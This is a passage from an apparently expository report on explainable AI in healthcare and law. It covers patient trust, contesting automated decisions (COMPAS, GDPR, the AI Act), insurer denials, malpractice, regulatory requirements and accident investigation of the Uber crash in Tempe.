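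Most patients seem open to AI in general. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 62% of 12,652 respondents felt positive about facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis, including 80% of those who called themselves AI experts and 46% of those with no knowledge of AI. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a Gallup poll that found patients more open to AI decisions than providers assume, as long as humans oversee those decisions.

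Patients are more cautious about particular uses of AI. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* gave patients hypothetical scenarios and found that they trusted a doctor working alone most, a doctor using a conventional risk score less, and a doctor using AI least. They were also more likely to say they would follow the advice if the doctor used a risk score than if the doctor used AI. This suggests that disclosing the use of AI can change some patients' choices, which supports the case for treating that use as an important fact.

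The AI's role matters too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants trusted a decision less if the AI had already suggested a diagnosis than if it had provided only extra analyses or images. Some worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, a reasonable fear given the experiments on over-reliance.

There is less evidence about which explanations patients prefer. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. This makes sense, since a counterfactual seems to tell people what they could change.

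The format of an explanation may matter as much as the method used to produce it. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), members of the public and medical students said they understood and trusted a simpler attribution method more than SHAP, but the difference seemed to come mainly from a preference for text. The study relied on participants' own judgments of how well they understood, which can be wrong.

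Explanations can help people reason better. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, some people who had misread a radiology report corrected themselves after seeing the explanation for an AI prediction, even though the prediction was also wrong. But explanations can also mislead, as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, so a hospital should test its explanations on patients before using them for consent.

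Information about performance also needs testing. In a study of 272 participants, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) found that stating a system's overall accuracy did not improve people's decisions, but describing its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants didn't report understanding the system any better, which suggests that people can make better use of a prediction without an explanation of the model.

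More detail can also upset people. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, a clinician said that explaining things made patients more anxious "nine times out of ten". That is one clinician's impression, and it may be a reason to explain more gently or ask first how much the patient wants to know.

### A conversation about stroke risk

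Ana, a hypothetical patient aged 74, has an irregular heartbeat and weak kidneys. A model predicts a 10% risk of stroke in the next five years if she doesn't take a blood thinner. Suppose trials show that the drug prevents half of such strokes and causes serious bleeding in three out of 100 patients like her.

If the prediction is right, treating 100 such patients would prevent five strokes and cause three serious bleeds. The clinic's software recommends the drug for anyone with a predicted risk above 8%, which includes Ana.

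Her doctor first tells her that software produced the estimate, then checks how the software has performed for similar people. Of 400 earlier patients with weak kidneys and a predicted risk of about 10%, 24 (6%) had a stroke. At that risk, for every 100 patients, the drug would prevent three strokes and cause three serious bleeds. With only 400 patients, the true risk could easily be from 4% to 8%, so the drug could prevent two to four strokes per 100 patients.

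The doctor also needs to know whether those 400 patients were taking a blood thinner. If many were, the 6% would understate Ana's risk without one, much as intensive care made asthma look harmless in the pneumonia data.

The choice now depends on how Ana weighs a stroke against a serious bleed. The 8% threshold reflects the clinic's own judgment about this, and she is free to disagree. She might accept the drug because she fears losing her speech most, or refuse it because she has already had one frightening bleed.

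Ana asks why her score is so high. The doctor reads out the main factors, which include a previous minor stroke. Ana says it was her sister who had the stroke. The doctor corrects the record, runs the model again and restarts the discussion of risk with the new score. The explanation was useful, although Ana learned almost nothing about how the model works.

The doctor could add that the model would predict a lower risk if Ana's blood pressure were 20 points lower. Ana might find that helpful, but the doctor shouldn't promise that blood-pressure tablets would reduce her risk by the same amount. Evidence of the tablets' effect has to come from trials.

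If the doctor advises against the drug, Ana may wonder why a person is overruling the software. Madanay et al. (2025) found that radiologists may lose patients' confidence when they recommend less testing than an AI, but may not when they recommend more. This could easily tempt the doctor to follow the software or not mention it. It would be better to show Ana the figures for patients like her, since they are why the doctor disagrees.

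Finally, the doctor asks Ana to explain the choice in her own words. Ankolekar reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty with health information, so a signature is weak evidence of understanding. Ana understands enough to decide if she says the drug would help about as many people like her as it would harm. The doctor needs to explain it again if she says the drug will stop her having a stroke.

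## What explanation does a person need to contest a decision?

The explanation a person needs depends on what they think went wrong. Someone who suspects a mistake in their record needs to see the record, while someone who suspects discrimination needs figures about many other people. Explaining the model's prediction about that person helps much more with the first complaint than with the second.

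### Five grounds for a challenge

Ben, a hypothetical patient aged 80, is in a rehabilitation unit after breaking a hip. A model predicts that he needs 14 days of care, so his health insurer stops paying after day 14. He could object on at least five grounds.

| Ground | Ben's objection | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | "The record says my daughter lives with me, but she moved out." | The data used, and a new prediction with the correction |
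| Unsuitable model | "I have Parkinson's disease, and hardly anyone in the training data did." | Error rates for similar patients |
| Discrimination | "It gives people from my ethnic group less care than they need." | Error rates for each group |
| Missing fact | "I live up three flights of stairs." | A full list of the model's inputs |
| Unjustified rule | "Why stop at 14 days if half of patients like me need longer?" | The reasons for the design |

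Wrong data is the easiest ground to prove. A local attribution may lead Ben to the entry about his daughter, but he could also find it by reading the whole record. The insurer then needs to correct the entry and run the model again. If the prediction rises from 14 days to 21, the mistake mattered. The second run is also a counterfactual, but it answers Ben's question directly because he chose the change.

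A chart of the ten most important factors doesn't show whether the model has stairs as an input, because stairs could rank eleventh. So Ben needs the full list of inputs. If stairs are not on it, a physiotherapist's report that he can't climb them is better evidence than any further detail about the model.

Error rates for people with Parkinson's disease may not exist. If the developers tested the model on only 12 such patients, nobody knows how accurate it is for Ben, which is a good reason for a person to review his case.

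The last objection is to the insurer's choice to turn an estimate into a limit, so no explanation of the model can settle it. The insurer has to defend that choice even if fourteen days is an excellent estimate of the median stay.

### Why one explanation cannot reveal systematic bias

Suppose the model underestimates the care that women need by three days on average. The chart explaining one woman's prediction of 14 days attributes it to her age, diagnosis and walking speed. A model without this bias could produce the same chart for her. Finding the bias requires comparing the predictions for women with the care they turned out to need, and her chart includes neither the other women nor the outcomes.

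A counterfactual that changes only her sex would show whether the model uses sex directly in her case. It would miss bias that enters through other inputs, as happened in the heart-attack model.

Health systems in the United States used an algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It scored patients by their predicted future costs and did not use race. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs. They estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

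A rejected patient could have received a truthful local explanation that their past costs were low, which sounds neutral. The researchers found the bias by comparing the health of many patients who had the same score. An individual patient can rarely make this comparison, so a challenge based on systematic bias usually needs a regulator, a court or a researcher who can obtain the data.

### COMPAS and State v. Loomis

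American courts faced these problems early with COMPAS, the commercial risk tool discussed in the section on interpretable models. In 2013, police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high-risk, and the judge cited the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison.

Loomis argued that he could not test the score because its maker kept the method secret. He also objected that it relied on data about groups and took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the public records and his own answers behind the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also allowed the score to take sex into account to improve accuracy.

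The court did bar judges from using a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports to judges to carry warnings, including that the maker does not disclose how the tool weighs its inputs and that some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. Loomis could dispute his data, but the court addressed group bias only with a general warning to judges.

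Even a decision based on wrong data can be hard to challenge if the model's weights are secret. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described in 2017 how a New York parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, who had an excellent prison record but a high COMPAS score. He found a wrong answer on the form but could not show how much it had affected his score. Running the tool again with the right answer would have shown the effect without revealing the formula.

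Differences in error rates between groups can also lead to disputes. ProPublica investigated COMPAS risk ratings of defendants in Broward County. Among those who were not arrested again within two years, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. The tool's maker replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both findings can be true at the same time.

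| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Rated high-risk | 50 | 30 |
| Reoffend, of those rated high-risk | 30 (60%) | 18 (60%) |
| Rated high-risk, of those who do not reoffend | 20 of 50 (40%) | 12 of 70 (17%) |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, but a much larger share of the harmless people in group A wrongly receive one. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot equalise both the reliability of its ratings and the share of harmless people it mislabels. Its users have to decide which kind of fairness matters more and justify that decision. The real records are of arrests, so heavier policing of one group would distort both measures.

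### Rights under data protection law

Article 15 of the EU's GDPR lets people obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them, with some exceptions, so they can check it for errors. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data.

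The word "solely" seems to exclude any system whose output goes to a human. The EU Court of Justice narrowed that exclusion in 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a person's credit score, and a bank then refused the loan. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A patient could make the same argument about a risk score that a hospital almost always follows. The argument would be much weaker if a doctor had examined the patient and weighed other evidence.

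In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in 2025, the same court described what an explanation must contain. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used their personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation.

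If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. A rule like this might have helped Loomis, since neither he nor the judge could see how COMPAS weighted its inputs.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules allow most significant automated decisions, provided that people receive information about them and can comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use health data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so having a staff member approve every output without looking should not count as meaningful involvement. Despite the differences between EU and UK law, Evans, Nance and colleagues (2025)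 conclude in *Explain Yourself* that both still uphold a right to an explanation of significant automated decisions.

### Does Article 86 of the AI Act apply yet?

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even when the decision is not fully automated. Under the provision, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask whoever used a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

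Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Article 86 probably has little practical effect yet, because Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part and applies only from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the same date for Article 6(2) and the related obligations. These guidelines are not binding, so a court could still read Article 86 differently.

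Many older systems may remain outside the rules for longer. Under the amended Act, a system already on the market before the high-risk rules apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private company could keep using an unchanged system indefinitely. Soares (2026) warned of this in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* before the Omnibus passed.

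### How much medical software Article 86 leaves out

Article 86, like the duty to disclose in Article 26(11), leaves out most diagnostic software, because software that reads scans normally falls under the Act through Annex I, as a medical device that needs an independent assessor's approval. The lawyer Nils Lölfing, quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), says the devices that need this approval are roughly those in Class IIa and above.

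The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) indicate where the boundary would fall once the rules apply.

| Use of AI | Within Article 86? |
|---|---|
| A public authority allocates home-care hours | Yes |
| A health insurer assesses an applicant's risk | Yes |
| An emergency department ranks patients without a clinical assessment | Yes |
| Triage software that is a medical device | Unclear |
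| A health insurer checks whether a claim is valid | Generally no |
| A hospital uses software to read a scan | Generally no |

The triage case is unclear because the draft classifies such devices under Annex I, but Annex III also mentions emergency triage. According to the Omnibus, one system can fall under both annexes, so a patient could argue that Article 86 still applies.

Some systems within Annex III are also exempt because they do only minor tasks. The draft gives the example of software that summarises medical reports for an official who must read the relevant parts before deciding on benefits. AlgoSoc warns that organisations could wrongly claim such exemptions and so avoid explaining their systems.

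The duty to explain falls on the organisation using the system. MediaLaws criticises this arrangement because it separates that organisation's responsibility from the developer's. A hospital may not know enough about a supplier's model to explain it, so it should get the information it needs when it buys the software.

The Act leaves the content of the explanation open, so the consumer organisation BEUC proposes in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation cover the system's purpose, the specific data used and how they led to the outcome. This would help someone find incorrect or missing data. A person alleging systematic bias would also need error rates for different groups.

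### Advice on getting a different result

Algorithmic recourse turns counterfactuals into advice on how to get a better decision. Suppose a hospital offers a knee operation only to patients whose predicted risk of a serious complication is 5% or less, and Cleo's predicted risk is 5.8%. The model adds 0.2 percentage points for each year of age and 0.1 for each kilogram of weight. She would qualify if she were four years younger or weighed eight kilograms less.

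The advice fails if Cleo can't follow it. She can't become younger, and losing eight kilograms may be unrealistic for someone whose knee hurts too much to exercise.

The advice can also fail because it ignores causes. If Cleo loses the weight by eating too little, the model will predict a lower risk, but malnutrition could make the operation more dangerous. Similarly, the visitor who used cough drops to get past the Covid model changed its prediction without changing whether they had Covid.

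Even good advice can go out of date. Suppose Cleo loses eight kilograms over six months, but the hospital retrains the model in that time and each kilogram now adds only 0.05 points. If nothing else has changed, her predicted risk is 5.4% and the hospital turns her down again. A bank could promise to honour its old criteria for a year. A hospital should be more careful, because the operation may be too dangerous, as the new model predicts. It should tell patients from the start that the criteria could change.

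With recourse, the original decision stands and the person has to change, whereas contesting the decision means arguing that the organisation should change it. Cleo might say that the hospital recorded her weight wrongly, or that a 5% limit is too strict for someone in so much pain. If a model unfairly penalised people from poor districts, recourse could mean advising them to move house, which would leave the unfairness in place. An organisation should therefore never offer recourse instead of a review.

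### Denials of medical care

Ben's case resembles the allegations in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in 2023. Families allege that UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, used a model called nH Predict to cut short older patients' care after they left hospital. UnitedHealth says the tool helps staff plan care and does not decide coverage.

The families allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, they suggest that many patients with good grounds for an appeal never made one. They don't show that 90% of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A notice that gave the specific reason for the denial and the data behind it might help more of the patients with good grounds than a chart of the model's weights would.

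In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them, but let the families proceed with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty of good faith. The insurance documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so it matters whether they did. Records of who reviewed each case, how long they spent on it and how often they departed from the model would be better evidence of this than feature attributions.

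People can make the same complaint about a system that is easy to understand. Cigna, another insurer, used software that compared diagnoses with a list of approved tests and procedures. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the company's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account and said the software was simple sorting technology, not AI. Anyone could understand a rule like that, but a patient could still object that no doctor had considered their case.

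The US Medicare agency told insurers in 2024 that they may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end care on that prediction alone. They must consider the individual patient's condition. Ben can therefore make a strong argument without an explanation of the model, by asking what the insurer knew about his recovery on day 14.

### When a doctor overrules the AI

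Patients can also contest a doctor's decision by suing for malpractice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research in which mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had also missed the problem.

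*NEJM AI* published the experiment in June 2025. AJMC (2026) gives its title as *Randomized study of the impact of AI on perceived legal liability for radiologists*, by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues. It had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

Fewer jurors sided with the patient when they learned the AI's error rate. This makes sense because when a condition is rare, many of the alerts are false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of them along with 49 of the 980 normal scans. Of its 67 alerts, 49 (73%) are false, so a radiologist who read every scan correctly would reject most of them. Jurors who know only that this patient had a bleed could easily assume that ignoring the alert was careless.

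A second reading of the scan also influenced jurors in a later experiment, which Penn State describes in *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Nearly 75% found that a radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care. This fell to 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, although the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Reading every scan twice would take time that many hospitals do not have.

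These experiments used hypothetical cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence. Real verdicts can't yet settle the question. In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), the head of a large American malpractice insurer says there have been almost no lawsuits involving AI, and warns that doctors may be at risk if they follow AI advice that departs from standard care. An earlier mock-jury study, described in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, found that rejecting such advice did not make doctors safer from liability.

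A doctor who overrules an alert should record what they saw and why they disagreed. The AI's error rate for similar scans would help a court decide whether overruling the alert was reasonable. A saved heat map could help either side. If it marked the bleed the doctor missed, the patient's lawyer could show jurors where the doctor should have looked. If it marked an irrelevant area, it would support the doctor's decision to reject the alert.

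The American Medical Association wants laws that protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. According to Bettelheim, it also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Disclosure would help both patients and doctors, who need error rates to argue about whether someone should have trusted the AI. Protecting doctors from liability could leave an injured patient with nobody to sue if there is no adequate insurance or other party to hold responsible.

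## What do regulators and accident investigators require?

Regulators rarely require an explanation of how a model reached its output. More often they require information about the product, such as its purpose and error rates, or some way for users to check the output. Accident investigators first need a record of what the system received, what it did and how people responded.

| Regime | Explanation of the model | Information about the product | Ability to check the output | Status in December 2026 |
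|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No general duty | Required | Required | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US test for decision support software | No | Recommended | Required for exemption from device law | In force |
| US certification of health records software | No | Required | No | Requirement about to end |
| UK medical device rules | No general duty | Required | No separate duty | In force, with voluntary AI guidance |
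| EU aviation guidance | Where developers or users need one | Expected | Expected | Guidance, not law |

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, gives as one reason for the law that opacity can hide unfair treatment. But the law's main transparency duty for high-risk systems mostly concerns information about the product.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. The developer must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. When appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people and describe the training data.

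The list mentions explanations only "where applicable". If a system can produce information that helps explain its output, the instructions must describe that capability, but the list does not require every system to have it. A court could still decide that hospitals cannot interpret some outputs without an explanation, but many outputs can be interpreted with much less. To interpret a 10% stroke risk, for example, a doctor needs to know that it covers five years and how accurate such estimates have been.

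Article 14, on human oversight, requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Explanation tools can help with interpretation, but supplying one doesn't show that oversight works. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, for example, heat maps did little to offset a biased model. A developer would get better evidence by giving clinicians wrong outputs and counting how many they reject.

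None of these duties applies yet. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

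According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, medical device industry groups asked for device law alone to govern their products, and the European Parliament proposed moving devices to the part of the EU AI Act's Annex I where the Act hardly applies directly. The final compromise kept devices fully within the Act. Most diagnostic software will therefore have to satisfy both device law and the Act, although some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may be exempt from the high-risk duties.

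The duties could still be reduced before they take effect. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, and it may then limit the matching duties in the AI Act, including those in Articles 13 and 14. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework after all. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly gave the EU more time.

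### Can a clinician check the basis of a recommendation?

US law approaches the problem through an exemption. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which puts it outside device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or a monitoring system.
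2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets these conditions. For the fourth, it recommends telling users what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in a patient's data. The account of the software's development should be in plain language, even if the software is complex or secret, and should describe the general method, the data and the results of validation studies.

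A doctor could review the basis of a recommendation in two ways. If the software matches a patient's record to a published guideline, the doctor can repeat the reasoning and reach an independent conclusion. A neural network's reasoning can't be repeated this way, but the doctor can check the inputs and judge whether the validation studies covered similar patients. FDA's recommendations mostly support this second kind of review. The agency comes closest to asking for a local explanation when it says that it helps to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, but it doesn't require any XAI method.

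The FDA excludes urgent decisions from the exemption because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. This exclusion affects many of the systems discussed so far.

| Software | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts heart disease over several years from routine records | FDA probably won't enforce device rules | A doctor has time to review it |
| Predicts a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours | Regulated device | Too urgent |
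| Analyses continuous readings from a bedside monitor | Regulated device | Uses a pattern of signals |
| Looks for a bleed on a brain scan | Regulated device | Analyses an image |
| Gives treatment advice directly to patients | Device | The user is not a health professional |

The first row reflects a change in 2026. FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that produced a risk score for a specific condition as a device. FDA still says that software giving one specific output fails the third condition, but it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers still face some uncertainty because many health care decisions could count as "time-critical," according to a commentary in the National Law Review.

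If software fails the test, FDA regulates it as a device and, for many products, reviews evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale. The law therefore relies on clinicians to check some software and on FDA to check the rest. This division is sensible if clinicians do check, but the doctors in the sepsis study by Nagendran and colleagues spent about as long on a case with an explanation as without one. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests to show that their software meets the fourth condition. Those tests should include some wrong recommendations.

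### The US is removing its label for predictive software

A separate American rule required something like a label for predictive tools in health records software certified under a programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified products.

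Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these include who built and paid for the tool, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds unsuitable uses. The software itself has had to give users access to a plain-language description, but none of the required information explains an individual prediction.

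ONC finalised its HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026, removing these requirements, often called AI "model cards". According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and some parts on 1 January 2027. Developers may still publish the information, but certification will no longer require them to.

ONC went ahead with removing the model cards, although it retreated on much of the rest of its proposal. It had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria but dropped 14, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final rule as significantly scaled back. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC justified the removal partly by a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit.

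The criticism is fair if the label was meant to improve bedside decisions, because a busy doctor is unlikely to read 31 entries. The entries are more useful to a hospital choosing between two sepsis alarms, which needs to know whether the developers tested each alarm on patients like its own. That information can prevent harm even if no doctor opens the label. Hospitals can still demand it in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little power to insist.

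### The UK's medical device regulator

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI with a medical purpose under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as amended. Manufacturers must show that a device is safe and performs as intended, and must supply instructions. Since June 2025, stricter rules in Great Britain have also required them to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. None of these rules contains a general duty to explain a model's predictions.

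The MHRA addresses the subject most directly in a set of transparency principles that it published with the FDA and Health Canada in 2024. The regulators define transparency as communicating appropriate information about a device, including its purpose, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. They advise manufacturers to consider who needs the information and when. The principles are voluntary and do not exclude devices whose logic nobody can explain.

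The MHRA has also studied explainability in its AI Airlock, a programme for testing new devices with their makers. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. For now, a hospital that wants explanations has to ask for them when it buys a system. In the NHS safety files described earlier, it can record how it will use them.

### Aviation's separate objectives for developers and pilots

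Aviation comes closest to requiring explanations. In guidance from 2024, EASA divides its explainability objectives according to who needs the explanation.

The first group of objectives serves engineers, certifiers and investigators. An applicant must identify these people, state what each needs to understand, and choose methods that meet those needs. The system must monitor whether its inputs and outputs stay within the limits its developers specified, and indicate the level of confidence in its output. It must also record the data needed to explain, after a flight, how it behaved.

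The second group serves people who use the system in operation, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. The applicant must decide which outputs need explaining, then make the explanations clear, valid and relevant to the task. The level of detail and the timing must suit the situation, and users should be able to ask for more.

An engineer testing a camera system that helps pilots line up with a runway may want a heat map to check that the network detects the runway's edges and not a nearby road. A pilot on final approach has no time to study a heat map. A message that glare has made the position estimate unreliable would be more useful, because the pilot can respond by flying manually or abandoning the landing.

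EASA uses "explainability" broadly enough to include a warning about glare or a recording of the flight, even though neither explains how a network calculated its output. The advantage is that EASA starts from what each person has to do, as Nyrup and Robinson recommend, and accepts any information that helps them do it.

These objectives are not yet binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards formal rules. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act will not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules about AI safety components. The Omnibus extended this obligation to further parts of aviation law.

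### Why investigators need records first

To explain a past prediction, an investigator has to run the explanation method on the model and inputs that produced it. Suppose an alarm fails to warn staff about a patient who later dies. The record listed the patient's heart rate as 90 at the time, but a nurse has since corrected it to 110. If the investigator uses the corrected record, the alarm may sound, and the SHAP scores will explain a prediction that the system never made.

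| Missing record | What the investigator cannot establish |
|---|---|
| Inputs as the model received them | Whether the model had wrong or incomplete data |
| Output and alarm threshold | Whether the model missed the danger or the threshold hid it |
| Versions of the model and other software | Whether a later update changed the result |
| What the screen showed | Whether staff had a chance to see the warning |
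| Operator's actions, with times | Whether anyone noticed, ignored or overrode it |

The hospital or supplier also has to keep a working copy of the old model, because an investigator can't reproduce a prediction from a version number alone. The clocks on different machines must agree, or the investigator may not be able to tell whether a doctor dismissed a warning before or after a test result arrived.

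Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and other articles will require developers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties take effect on the same postponed dates as Articles 13 and 14. Six months may be too short in medicine, since a tumour that software missed might not cause symptoms for two years. The Act also doesn't generally require logs to contain everything needed to rerun a prediction, so hospitals should agree with their suppliers on what to log before an accident happens.

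### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A human operator was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, used the car's logs to reconstruct how the software had interpreted its detections of her, and published its report in 2019.

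| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not in the way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the way |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the way |
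| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the way |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time for the car to stop. The car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, travelling at nearly 45 mph. Firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, could have stopped it in about 28 metres. It didn't brake because the software predicted that she would stay out of its way.

The changing labels caused much of this error. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

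The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was also designed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. When the delay ended, the software sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently, since it was designed not to brake hard if that could no longer prevent a collision. The car was travelling at about 39 mph just before impact. A simple calculation shows that full braking from 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph, which Herzberg would have been much more likely to survive.

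Records of the operator mattered as much as those of the software. A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down for most of the last six seconds before impact, and a streaming service's records showed that a television programme was playing on the operator's phone. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked afterwards. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of operators, among other factors.

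### What an attribution method could have added

A feature attribution might have helped explain why the labels kept changing. With DeepLIFT, a natural baseline would have been the sensor data from just before a change. The scores would then have divided the change from "other" to "bicycle" among the parts of the scene. They might have shown, for example, that the label changed when the wheels became easier to distinguish from Herzberg's body. Engineers could have used this finding to find similar cases and collect better training data.

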